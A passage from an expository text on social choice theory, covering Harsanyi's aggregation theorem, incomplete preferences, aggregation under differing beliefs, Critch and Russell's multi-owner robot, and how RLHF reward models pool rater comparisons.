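One can also hold that fairness concerns how the hospital chooses and adds nothing to the value of the outcome. The hospital could then agree that A, B and the toss are equally good and still have a duty to toss. The theorem would correctly describe which lotteries are better, but an option could rank highest and still be impermissible. Hammond's conditions exclude this duty. They imply that if the hospital may choose either A or B when those are the only options, it may also choose A when the alternative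 is a toss. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) also move from society's preferences to its actions. They argue that welfare analysis based on Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism may overlook important distributional considerations.

The strength of such a duty matters when tossing makes the outcome worse. If the delay from tossing reduces the recipient's benefit to 0.9, a duty that only breaks ties no longer applies, and the hospital may give the kidney to Ann or Bob straight away. A stronger duty would require the hospital to toss anyway and knowingly choose the option it ranks lower.

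## When some outcomes cannot be compared

The hospital had to choose between two patients with equal claims, but in other cases nobody can say that two outcomes are equally good or that either is better. We can tell these cases apart by improving one outcome slightly. If A and B are equally good, giving Ann slightly more in A makes A better than B. So if A is still no better than B after that improvement, the two were not equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz called this insensitivity to small improvements the mark of incommensurability.

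Suppose a trustee has to choose for Ann and Bob among A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.6, 0.6) and a fair coin toss between A and B, where each pair lists Ann's utility and then Bob's. She accepts independence and ex ante Pareto, but she can't settle how much Ann's utility should count against Bob's, because every weight on Ann from 0.3 to 0.7 seems defensible to her. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover her judgements, because they don't form a complete ordering.

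### Many utility functions instead of one

A set of utility functions can represent a ranking in which some lotteries cannot be compared. Lottery L is at least as good as lottery M when every function in the set gives L at least as much expected utility as M. If some functions give L more expected utility and others give M more, the ranking does not compare them.

The trustee's set contains one function, w·U_Ann + (1−w)·U_Bob, for each weight w in her range. As before, C is worth 0.6 and the toss 0.5 at every weight, so C is better. A is worth anything from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the weight, so she can't compare it with C or the toss. She can't compare A with B either, because A is worth more when w is above 0.5 and less when it is below. She still can't compare A with any of the three if it is raised to (1.05, 0).

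Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, build on a result proved by Shapley and Baucells and by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. With finitely many outcomes, any transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence and a slightly strengthened continuity condition can be represented by a set of utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set, and the ranking is complete exactly when a single function is enough. Danan and colleagues assume that each person's ranking and the group's ranking satisfy these conditions, and that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall.

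They prove that each function in the group's set is then a weighted sum, with no negative weights, of one function from each person's set. If some group function were not such a sum, there would be two lotteries L and M such that everyone's functions favoured L while that group function favoured M, which would violate the Pareto condition. (The argument needs a technical assumption, without which some group functions are only limits of weighted sums.)

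Ann's and Bob's rankings are complete, so each of them has one utility function and only the weights can vary. The theorem then gives a convex set of weights, which for two people is a range like the trustee's. Harsanyi's theorem is the case where this range is a single point. If the range runs from 0 to 1, the ranking compares two lotteries only when neither is better for one person and worse for the other.

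A group can also rank outcomes that its members cannot compare. If neither Ann nor Bob can compare two holidays, each has several functions, and the theorem lets the group keep one of them and rank the holidays anyway. To prevent this, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* adds the condition that if no member thinks L at least as good as M, the group may not think so either. Then, as long as everyone's functions agree about at least one pair of outcomes, the group's set must include, with some weights, every combination of members' functions. If Ann and Bob have the same set of functions, the two conditions together require the group to adopt that set.

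The gaps may reflect ignorance instead of indecision. Danan and colleagues point out that people may have complete preferences that others can only partly identify. People can also disagree about how averse to inequality a policy should be. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, study partial orderings for problems where this happens, such as pandemic policy.

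### Gaps in what is good for one person

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, give up completeness, continuity and independence. They start with a single transitive ranking of the prospects that a person might face, where a prospect is a lottery over levels of well-being. The same ranking applies to everyone, and it may have gaps. Three conditions connect it with the group's ranking:

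- Anteriority: if each person faces the same prospect under L as under M, then L and M are equally good.
- Reduction to prospects: when everyone is certain to end up at the same level as everyone else, the group's ranking matches the individual ranking.
- Two-stage anonymity: swapping people's places in one branch of a lottery makes no difference to its value.

They prove that L is at least as good as M exactly when an equal chance of being each person under L is at least as good a prospect as an equal chance of being each person under M. This is the test Harsanyi's impartial observer applies, except that it does not assume expected utility theory. The proof is easy to follow for A and C if the numbers stand for levels that mean the same for Ann and Bob.

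1. A is the same as ½A + ½A. Swapping Ann and Bob in one branch gives ½A + ½B, so A is as good as the toss.
2. Under the toss, each person has an even chance of 1 or 0. By anteriority, the toss is as good as a lottery that gives both of them 1 or both of them 0.
3. C gives both of them 0.6. So A and C compare in the same way as, for one person, an even chance of 1 or 0 compares with 0.6 for certain.

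If there is no fact about which of those prospects is better for a person, there is also no fact about whether A or C is better. But A, B and the toss are equally good however many gaps the individual ranking has. This theorem therefore doesn't allow for the trustee's uncertainty about whose gains count for more, because anonymity already settles that. She can keep her range of weights only if she doubts that Ann's and Bob's numbers are on the same scale, or if she isn't impartial.

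The theorem is much less specific than Harsanyi's about what to add up. If a set of functions represents the individual ranking, the group adds Ann's and Bob's values under each function and ranks two options only when the totals agree on their order. But an individual ranking that depends only on the worst possible result also satisfies the conditions. The group ranking then depends only on how badly off the worst-off person might be, which few utilitarians would accept.

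### Optimal and maximal options

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen calls an option optimal, or best, if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no available option is better. In a complete ordering, every maximal option is also optimal. Sen applies the distinction to Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Both haystacks are maximal and starving isn't, so the ass has good reason to eat from either.

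None of the trustee's four options is optimal. C comes closest, but A is better than C on her highest weights, and B is better than C on her lowest. A, B and C are all maximal, but the toss is not, because C is better than the toss.

A partial ordering can have an optimal option. If the trustee narrowed her range of weights to 0.45–0.55, she still couldn't compare A with B, but C would be better than both. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, makes a similar point about policy. When people's preferences are incomplete, many or even all allocations can be Pareto optimal, yet an incomplete utilitarian ordering can single out one of them.

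When no option is optimal, the natural choice rule is to take any maximal option. If there are finitely many options and the ranking is transitive, at least one is maximal, because moving repeatedly to a better option never leads back to an earlier one and so must end.

### A permitted route to a worse lottery

Choosing any maximal option can lead to a worse result over several decisions. Suppose the trustee has already arranged C. She may exchange it for A, because C isn't better than A, and later exchange A for the toss, because A isn't better than the toss. If she makes both exchanges, Ann and Bob each go from a utility of 0.6 to an expected utility of 0.5, and the trustee ends up with a lottery that is worse than C on every weight.

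Hammond's conditions on decision trees exclude this pattern because they require acceptable choices to fit a complete ordering. But the trustee is in a better position than someone with cyclic preferences, who prefers each swap that leads her back to where she began. The trustee prefers neither of her swaps and may refuse both. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, note that arguments of this kind against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best arguments against cyclic preferences.

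She could avoid the problem by picking a weight and always acting on it. At 0.65, she would accept A and then keep it. Her choices would fit a complete ordering even though her judgements about value didn't. But she would also favour Ann in every later decision, and she has no better reason for 0.65 than for 0.45.

Looking ahead helps only if she knows which offers are coming. If she expects to accept the toss later, giving up C for A amounts to giving up C for the toss, and she should refuse. But she can't tell from her ranking whether she will accept the toss.

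Even when the trustee cannot predict the next offer, she can still remember past ones and refuse any option worse than one she has already turned down, unless nothing else is left. Having given up C, she must then keep A, because the toss is worse than C. But her choice between A and the toss now depends on an option that may no longer be available. Another trustee with the same judgements, who was given A at the start, may accept the toss. Hammond and McClennen would disagree about whether this is acceptable, as they do about keeping to earlier plans.

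In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley uses a puzzle about choosing between a scuba diving holiday and a safari to argue that someone with incomplete preferences can still choose rationally over time. He suggests that the relation between preference and rational permission is subtler than people usually assume. The trustee's case supports him, because giving up C changes what she may do but not how she ranks A and the toss.

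The trustee could also say that each step was permissible and that the result is just bad luck. That might be an adequate defense if she were choosing only for herself, but it is a poor answer to Ann and Bob, who both lost something she could have kept for them.

### Hare's case

A single choice that involves risk can also cause trouble. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers people who have no preference between two items and still have none when one gets slightly better. Francis and Gustafsson illustrate his puzzle with someone who has no preference between being a lawyer and being a poet, even if one job pays $1 more. She can choose between two gambles in which a fair coin decides her career.

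| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

Stochastic dominance requires her to prefer the sweetened gamble, since it gives her the same chance of each career and an extra dollar whichever she gets. But if the coin lands heads, she gets to be a lawyer under the plain gamble or a slightly richer poet under the sweetened one, and she has no preference between them. She also has no preference between the two outcomes if it lands tails. According to a principle called statewise maximality, she therefore doesn't have to prefer the sweetened gamble.

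The main argument for statewise maximality is that the chooser knows she would have no preference if she saw how the coin landed, and it seems permissible to defer to her better-informed self. Francis and Gustafsson reply that people can't always defer in this way. Suppose one gamble pays a bonus on heads and another pays the same bonus on tails. Someone who saw how the coin landed would prefer the gamble that paid the bonus, but she should be indifferent beforehand.

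Another argument is that gambles matter only as a means to outcomes, so a state in which she prefers neither gamble's outcome should not count in favor of either gamble. Francis and Gustafsson show that this leads to a cycle. Take three equally likely states, and let "lawyer+" be the lawyer's job with a bonus.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Lawyer+ | Poet | Lawyer |
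| G₂ | Lawyer | Lawyer+ | Poet |
| G₃ | Poet | Lawyer | Lawyer+ |

G₁ gives a better outcome than G₂ in state 1, and the chooser has no preference between their outcomes in the other two states, so G₁ would be preferable to G₂. By the same reasoning, G₂ would be preferable to G₃, and G₃ to G₁. Francis and Gustafsson think people should instead count the considerations that favour each outcome. The two gambles on the coin offer the same prospects of fulfilment, and the sweetened one offers more money.

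They also argue directly that she shouldn't care which career goes with heads. In their example, someone facing an even chance of an apple or poison has no reason to care which goes with heads, and the same is true of an orange or poison. They then consider three equally likely states that yield an apple, an orange and poison, in that order.

1. Swap the apple and the poison, to get poison, orange, apple.
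2. Swap the poison and the orange, to get orange, poison, apple.
3. Swap the poison and the apple, to get orange, apple, poison.

Each swap leaves one state unchanged, so she can ignore that state, and the remaining swap doesn't matter to her. By transitivity, the last gamble is as good as the first. Both give poison in the third state, so she can ignore that state too. The apple and the orange have changed places in the other states, which makes no difference even though she can't compare the two fruits. The same reasoning lets her swap the careers in the plain gamble, and adding a dollar to each then makes the gamble better.

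Ranking options by a set of utility functions leads to the same conclusion, because every function that assigns positive value to the extra dollar gives the sweetened gamble a higher expected utility. Anyone who accepts statewise maximality must therefore reject this method of ranking lotteries. *Hard Choices Made Harder* shows that, for people with attitudes like these, no decision theory can satisfy a handful of individually plausible constraints together.

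### Dominance arguments against incompleteness

Suppose the trustee could also choose D = (0.45, 0.45). A is worth only 0.3 on some of her weights, and B is worth only 0.3 on others, so neither is better than D. But the toss between A and B is worth 0.5 on every weight, so it is better than D. Ex ante Pareto alone implies this, since Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of 0.5 under the toss. The trustee must therefore prefer the toss to D, even though neither of its possible results is better than D.

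This violates negative dominance, the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, finds the same conflict within one person's preferences. His example is Mira, who values marbles and matchsticks but can't always compare them, and who is risk-neutral about each. In the "Hard Game", a coin is tossed. Mira gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles if it lands heads, and gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks if it lands tails. She prefers neither result to what she has, but on average she gains one of each.

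Independence nevertheless requires her to prefer the game. Write (4, −2) for gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles.

1. Mira is indifferent between her present holdings and an even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0). The same is true of an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. By independence, she is indifferent between her holdings and a roll of a four-sided die that yields each of those four results with equal probability.
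3. Improve the die roll by changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). She must now prefer it to her holdings.
4. An even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is as good for her as (4, −2), and an even chance of (−4, 4) or (0, 4) is as good as (−2, 4). So the improved die roll is as good as the Hard Game.

Lederman explains why this is odd. If Mira could choose among her holdings and the two possible results, she would have no preference. But if a coin toss between the two results replaces them as an option, she has a clear preference, although she has no liking for coin tosses. Francis and Gustafsson don't find such a preference strange. They describe a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of vacation, and a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. Someone might be unable to compare the first job with either of the others and still prefer it to the gamble,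 because it offers more money and more vacation than the gamble does on average.

*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) argues from negative dominance that no lives are incomparable. Suppose nobody can compare an artist's life with a banker's, and a coin toss decides what Ann and Bob become.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann an artist, Bob a banker | Ann a banker, Bob an artist |
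| Second | Both artists, Ann slightly richer | Both bankers |

Bob has the same chances under both lotteries, and Ann's are slightly better under the second, so the second is better by ex ante Pareto. But if the two lives are incomparable, neither two artists nor two bankers are better than an artist and a banker. Making one of the two artists slightly richer doesn't change that. Negative dominance therefore implies that the second lottery is not better. The argument doesn't assume expected utility theory, because Ann's prospects improve by stochastic dominance.

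The same argument works with groups in place of Ann and Bob, for example if nobody can compare giving everyone in a group a modestly good life with giving half of them excellent lives and the other half mediocre ones. It also works with non-existence in place of the banker's life, which is a problem for the view that adding a person with a slightly good life makes the world neither better nor worse nor exactly as good. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, work out which population theories someone can hold if they rank outcomes by a set of utility functions.

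Rejecting ex ante Pareto, as egalitarians who care about final outcomes already do, avoids the argument, but a concern for equality doesn't support this response in every version of the example. If we make an outcome of the first lottery slightly worse instead of making Ann richer, the second lottery always leaves both people with the same kind of life, so equality gives no reason to rank it lower.

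Rejecting negative dominance seems more promising. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* includes a weaker principle, which requires only that some outcome of the better lottery be better than some outcome of the other on every acceptable way of filling the gaps in the ranking. Two artists with a bonus are better than a mixed pair if an artist's life is at least as good as a banker's, and two bankers are better than a mixed pair if a banker's life is better. The trustee can say the same about D. A is better than D when w is above 0.45, and B is better than D when w is below 0.55, so at least one of them is better than D on every weight.

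This defence suits a trustee who thinks that some weight in her range may be correct, or that the range reflects vagueness in the word "better". It is harder to accept if she thinks that no weight is correct, because she has to explain why ways of completing the ranking should matter when none of them is true. She could answer that Ann and Bob matter more to her than the ranking does, and that each has better prospects under the toss than under D.

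## When people hold different beliefs

The trustee could work out Ann's and Bob's prospects from a coin toss because everyone agreed that the coin was fair. Harsanyi's theorem likewise assumes that each lottery comes with its probabilities and that every member of the group uses the same ones. But people deciding whether to build a dam or sign a treaty often have different estimates of the probabilities.

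In 1954, Leonard Savage published the standard theory of decisions in which no probabilities are given. The options are gambles that assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. He proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy his axioms ranks them by expected utility. Those preferences determine the person's probabilities as well as her utilities, so two people can differ in both.

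Suppose Ann is 80 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow, and Bob is 80 per cent sure that it won't. Take the outcomes A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.6) again, with Ann's utility first. A gamble that yields A if it rains and B if it stays dry gives each of them an expected utility of 0.8 by their own beliefs. C gives each of them only 0.6, so ex ante Pareto ranks the gamble above C. But if the group gives their utilities equal weight, A and B are both worse than C, so the gamble is certain to turn out worse than C. McCarthy describes this as an apparent pathology of ex ante Pareto.

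### The impossibility results

The conflict can arise without equal weights. Mongin proved a general result in 1995, and Mongin and Pivato restate it for two people. Suppose Ann, Bob and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms, the group respects unanimity, and Ann and Bob have different utility functions. Then, except in some special cases, Ann and Bob must have the same probabilities. The rain example shows why.

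1. As in Harsanyi's theorem, Pareto indifference makes the group's value for any gamble a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities, with weights a and b. Each expected utility now uses that person's own probabilities.
2. If outcome x occurs when it rains, it adds 0.8a·U_Ann(x) + 0.2b·U_Bob(x) to this sum. If x occurs when it stays dry, it adds 0.2a·U_Ann(x) + 0.8b·U_Bob(x).
3. The group also has a single utility function of its own, which it multiplies by its probability of rain or of dry weather. So the two expressions in step 2 must be multiples of the same function, apart from a constant.
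4. They can't be, because Ann's utility counts for sixteen times as much relative to Bob's in the first expression as in the second. The only exceptions are when a or b is zero, which strong Pareto excludes, or when Bob's utilities are a rescaled or reversed copy of Ann's.

If Ann and Bob had the same probabilities, the group would use those probabilities and Harsanyi's weighted sum of their utilities. If they had the same utilities, the group would use those utilities and a weighted average of their probabilities.

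Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, had reached a related conclusion with a different argument. They consider a group that forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. If the group also accepts every belief that all its members share and always makes Pareto-optimal decisions, its beliefs must be those of one member. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, proves Harsanyi's theorem in a different version of expected utility theory, but only under assumptions that he calls very stringent.

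Weakening expected utility theory does little to resolve the conflict. Mongin and Pivato report that it remains even if statewise dominance replaces Savage's main axiom, the counterpart of independence. The rain example relied only on dominance, since C was better than the gamble in either weather. Savage also assumes that a person ranks outcomes the same way in every state of the world. Without that assumption, the group could favour Ann when it rains and Bob when it stays dry, but its preferences would no longer determine a unique set of probabilities, so nobody could treat any one set as the group's beliefs.

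### A duel

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Either can back down, but if they fight, one of them will die.

| | First man wins | Second man wins | No duel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's utility | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| Second man's utility | −5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | −4 | −4 | 0 |

Each man is 85 per cent sure that he will win, so each has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10 from fighting, and both prefer the duel. If they held the same belief about who would win, whatever it was, their expected utilities would add up to −4, so at least one of them would refuse.

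Ex ante evaluation starts from how good each option is for each person, given that person's own beliefs, and it ranks the duel above no duel. Ex post evaluation starts from how good each outcome would be for the group, then applies a single set of probabilities. It ranks the duel below no duel whatever those probabilities are, because the total is −4 in either case. When everyone shares the same probabilities, a utilitarian gets the same ranking from both methods. In Diamond's coin toss, the two methods give different rankings even with shared probabilities, but only for someone who cares about more than the total.

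### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that agreement like the gentlemen's should not count. He calls unanimity spurious when people agree on a preference but not on their reasons for it. In his example, an international organisation will pay for a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour if the people of the poor country agree. Some of them expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that their traditional way of life will end, which they welcome because they think it backward. The others treasure that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect only a little extra trade. Each group would oppose the bridge if it shared the other's forecast.

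Mongin thinks that people's preference for something does not by itself give an outside observer a reason to rank it higher. Only their reasons for preferring it can do that, and in the bridge case those reasons conflict, so the observer has no reason to support or oppose the bridge. But the duel's total utility is known in advance, so an observer who adds utilities has a reason to oppose it.

If two people's probabilities differ at all, and they disagree about which of two outcomes is better, Savage's axioms imply that there are infinitely many pairs of gambles on which their unanimity is spurious, meaning that they agree for opposite reasons.

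### Counting only agreement based on shared beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues keep the Pareto principle but restrict it to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. The duel isn't one of these options, so the principle no longer requires the group to favor it just because both gentlemen agree to fight.

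This condition holds exactly when the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs, with belief weights that add up to 1. As in Harsanyi's theorem, a further condition is needed to ensure that no weight is negative. Although the condition is about shared beliefs, it also determines what the group should believe when its members disagree. The proof first shows that the group's probability for an event can depend only on the members' probabilities for it. Since the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up, this dependence must be linear.

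With equal weights, the group assigns each gentleman an even chance of winning and an expected utility of −2. The weights on beliefs can differ from the weights on utilities, so an engineer's opinion can count for more without her interests counting for more. But the belief weights are the same for every event, so a group can't defer to the engineer about bridges and to a doctor about disease.

Averaging can also discard information. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, Ann and Bob give three states probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Ann then privately learns that the third state is false, and Bob learns that the first is false.

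| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's probability | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Bob's probability | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

Together, their information proves that the second state is true, yet the average gives it a probability of only 0.04. Suppose one gamble pays them both in states 1 and 3, and another pays them both the same amount in state 2. Each thinks the first gamble has a 96 per cent chance of paying. Since they agree on the probabilities, even the restricted Pareto condition requires the group to prefer that gamble, although it is certain to pay nothing. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adds that anyone who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the condition can see which states each person has ruled out, and so could pool the information instead.

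Averaging probabilities also makes the group's response to new evidence depend on whether it averages before or after updating. Suppose Ann thinks a hypothesis 90 per cent likely and Bob thinks it 50 per cent likely, so the average is 70 per cent. They then see evidence that both consider three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Updating the average gives 87.5 per cent, but averaging their updated probabilities gives 85.7 per cent. Taking the geometric average of their odds avoids this. Ann's odds of 9 to 1 and Bob's of 1 to 1 combine to 3 to 1, which the evidence raises to 9 to 1. If they update first, their odds become 27 to 1 and 3 to 1, which also combine to 9 to 1. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that a group that maximises expected utility, updates in the standard Bayesian way and meets minimal Pareto and continuity conditions must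 combine values linearly and beliefs geometrically.

One can also test for bets without settling what the group should believe. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) count unanimity only if a single set of beliefs could justify everyone's shared preference. The duel fails this test because each gentleman needs a probability of winning above five-sixths for fighting to be worthwhile, and no shared belief can make both probabilities that high.

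### Deciding as one would with full information

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) rejects ex ante Pareto even in some cases where everyone agrees on the probabilities. In one example, Teresa can give one of two medicines to Adam and Bill, children who will otherwise go blind. The first medicine leaves both with considerably impaired sight (utility 0.8 each). The second leaves one child with excellent sight (utility 1) and the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65). Each child is equally likely to get the better result, so the second medicine gives each an expected utility of 0.825.

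Teresa doesn't know which child would end up at 0.65 under the second medicine. She cares enough about equality that, if she found out, she would choose the first medicine and give both children 0.8, whichever child it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now. Their principle is that if someone would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, she should rank them that way before she knows the state. Teresa might object that a guardian looking after either child's interests would want the second medicine, but the guardians would want it only because they too lack information, and one of them would oppose it if he knew how it would turn out.

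The argument applies to the duel even if the observer has no concern for equality. An observer who adds utilities would oppose the duel if she knew who would win, whichever man it was. She can therefore rank it below no duel without judging who is the better shot, which makes this argument more secure than one that depends on averaging beliefs.

The principle does not apply when the ranking depends on the state. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would want the second medicine in one state and the first in the other. Likewise, an observer who wants to preserve the poor country's traditions would favour the bridge only if trade stayed small.

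Mongin and Pivato also report a general objection that Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse raise against ex post evaluation. An outcome in one description is a gamble in a more detailed one. The winner of the duel, for example, might die of his wounds or hang for murder, and the two men might disagree about how likely that is. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse construct a case in which an ex post observer keeps reversing her preference as she describes the outcomes in more detail. The objection applies to the duel only if some further detail could make the total positive.

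### Respecting the agreement anyway

The case for ex ante Pareto is stronger when the aim is a fair agreement. McCarthy contrasts two views of ethics. Someone who sees ethics mainly as a way to coordinate action for good outcomes may want to use only objective probabilities. Someone who sees it as a search for a fair compromise between people with diverse beliefs and goals may accept everyone's own probabilities, however irrational, and care more about respecting unanimity than about avoiding the pathology. On the second view, agreement is valuable partly because people can reach it without first settling their disagreements. An arbitrator who overrules them because she thinks one is mistaken substitutes her judgement for theirs.

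Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve question whether respect for autonomy supports ex ante Pareto, even for adults. Deferring to a badly informed preference may not promote a person's autonomy, and Teresa would not be interfering with any choice that Adam and Bill had a right to make, because the medicine is hers to give. Both authors allow that the answer may be different for someone the two parties have hired to pursue their expected interests. The duel raises the question of rights more directly, since the gentlemen are risking their own lives. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that it shouldn't take place. Even if a group ranks the duel below no duel, it still has to decide whether anyone may stop it.

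### Weights that follow predictions

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study an agent that acts for several people, such as a robot with two owners. They look for policies that are Pareto optimal when each owner judges them by their own beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and their robot will divide it. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green.

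If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. They are betting on the colour, and as with the duel, the bet is certain to lower the total, here from 40 to 30.

No fixed weights on their utilities produce this policy. If Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always splits the cake. If it is higher, Alice always gets everything, and if it is lower, Bob does. Even at the two borderline weights, where the robot can break ties according to colour, either Alice or Bob expects a utility of at most 20.

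Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some initial weights w_A and w_B, the robot always chooses an action that maximises

w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B.

Here P_A is the probability Alice originally assigned to everything the robot has observed so far, given its own actions. E_A is the utility she expects from the action after updating her beliefs on those observations. P_B and E_B are the same quantities for Bob. The formula follows because a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities, each calculated using that owner's beliefs. Alice multiplies the utility she would get after each sequence of observations by her probability for that sequence, and Bob does the same with his. If they have the same beliefs, P_A always equals P_B, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

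Now suppose the robot divides a cake on each of two days, starting with equal weights. Alice and Bob each keep their earlier beliefs about each day's cake, and both think the two cakes' colours are independent.

| Colours seen | Alice's weight to Bob's | Who gets that day's cake |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 9 to 1 | Alice |
| Green | 1 to 9 | Bob |
| Red, then red | 81 to 1 | Alice |
| One of each | 1 to 1 | Half each |
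| Green, then green | 1 to 81 | Bob |

Alice expects 27 on the first day and 0.81 × 30 + 0.18 × 20 = 27.9 on the second, for a total of 54.9. Bob expects the same. Splitting both cakes would give each of them 40, and betting separately on each day's colour would give each an expected 54.

On the second day, the robot may have to divide a second cake that is green. If the first cake was red, it cuts the green cake in half, but if the first was also green, it gives the second to Bob. Alice and Bob each value a given share the same in both cases, so no fixed ranking of who gets how much cake can explain the difference. The weights shifted in the same way in step 4 of the impossibility proof, where Ann's utility counted for more in the rain. Critch and Russell keep ex ante Pareto and let the weights depend on what happens, so they describe a choice rule.

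The rule does rank whole policies, by the weighted sum of the utilities Alice and Bob each expect from them. One could even call it expected utility maximisation, since Critch and Russell show that the robot acts as if a hidden coin had decided whether it lives in a world with Alice's beliefs and utilities or Bob's, and as if it were learning which. But nobody believes there was such a coin. One could also follow Hammond and include the colours in the description of the outcome, so that half a cake after red differs from half a cake after green. That would restore a fixed ranking, but the added detail would record only who had predicted correctly.

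The rule also depends on Critch and Russell's strong assumption that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still don't want to revise their own. If Alice were confident only because she had seen the baker's order, Bob would have good reason to change his mind once he learned how sure she was, and a policy based on his original beliefs would take advantage of his ignorance.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) build a simple agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. The agent moves around a grid on behalf of two parties who want it to reach different goals. The first believes that every move succeeds, and the second believes that a fifth of them go astray. In a run where every move succeeded, the agent initially headed for the second party's goal. After eight successes, the second party's weight relative to the first's had fallen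 to about a sixth of its starting value (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), and the agent turned towards the first party's goal.

Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing party expected during each run. Its expectations stayed high until the agent turned against it, and then fell sharply. That party then has a reason to stop cooperating, just as Ann had a reason to complain about Myerson's kind of plan once it gave her nothing. In Hammond's terms, the agent violates consistency because it treats a decision in the middle of the tree differently from the same decision on its own. Alice and Bob can expect to gain from their robot only if they can rely on each other to leave it running after one of them has lost.

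The lost influence also affects later decisions unrelated to the bet. After one red cake, the robot will help Bob at Alice's expense only if he gains more than nine times what she loses, even if he needs medicine and she wants dessert. In another run by Desai and colleagues, the agent's first move did not go as intended. The first party had assigned that event zero probability, so the party's weight fell to zero and could never recover.

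## What a reward model adds up when ratings are pooled

Critch and Russell's robot had each owner's preferences and beliefs to work from, but a company that trains a language model usually has much less information. It shows people pairs of responses to the same prompt, asks which is better, and pools the answers. It then fits a reward model to predict those answers by giving each response a numerical score, and trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Engineers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

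*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that alignment researchers often cite Harsanyi to argue for combining people's preferences. An early forum post about coherent extrapolated volition applied his theorem to the combined values of all humanity. That post assumed a utility function for every person, but a company training a reward model has only people's answers about which response is better. Even if the raters satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions, the scores fitted to those answers can differ from the sum of utilities in his theorem.

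### Fitting scores to comparisons

The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If responses a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), a rater picks a with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent and a lead of 4 gives 98 per cent. Fitting starts from the collected answers and searches for the scores that make them most probable. With one pair and many answers, the fitted lead is the natural logarithm of the odds. If 88 per cent of answers favour a, its lead is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

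If one rater's choices follow this formula, with her utilities in place of the scores, we can infer the differences between her utilities from enough of her answers. Problems arise when several such raters disagree.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters value a 2 units more than b, 40 per cent value b 4 units more than a, and a unit means the same for everyone.

| | Share of raters | Utility of a minus utility of b | Chance of picking a |
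|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 2 | 0.881 |
| Minority | 40% | −4 | 0.018 |
| All raters (average) | 100% | −0.4 | 0.536 |

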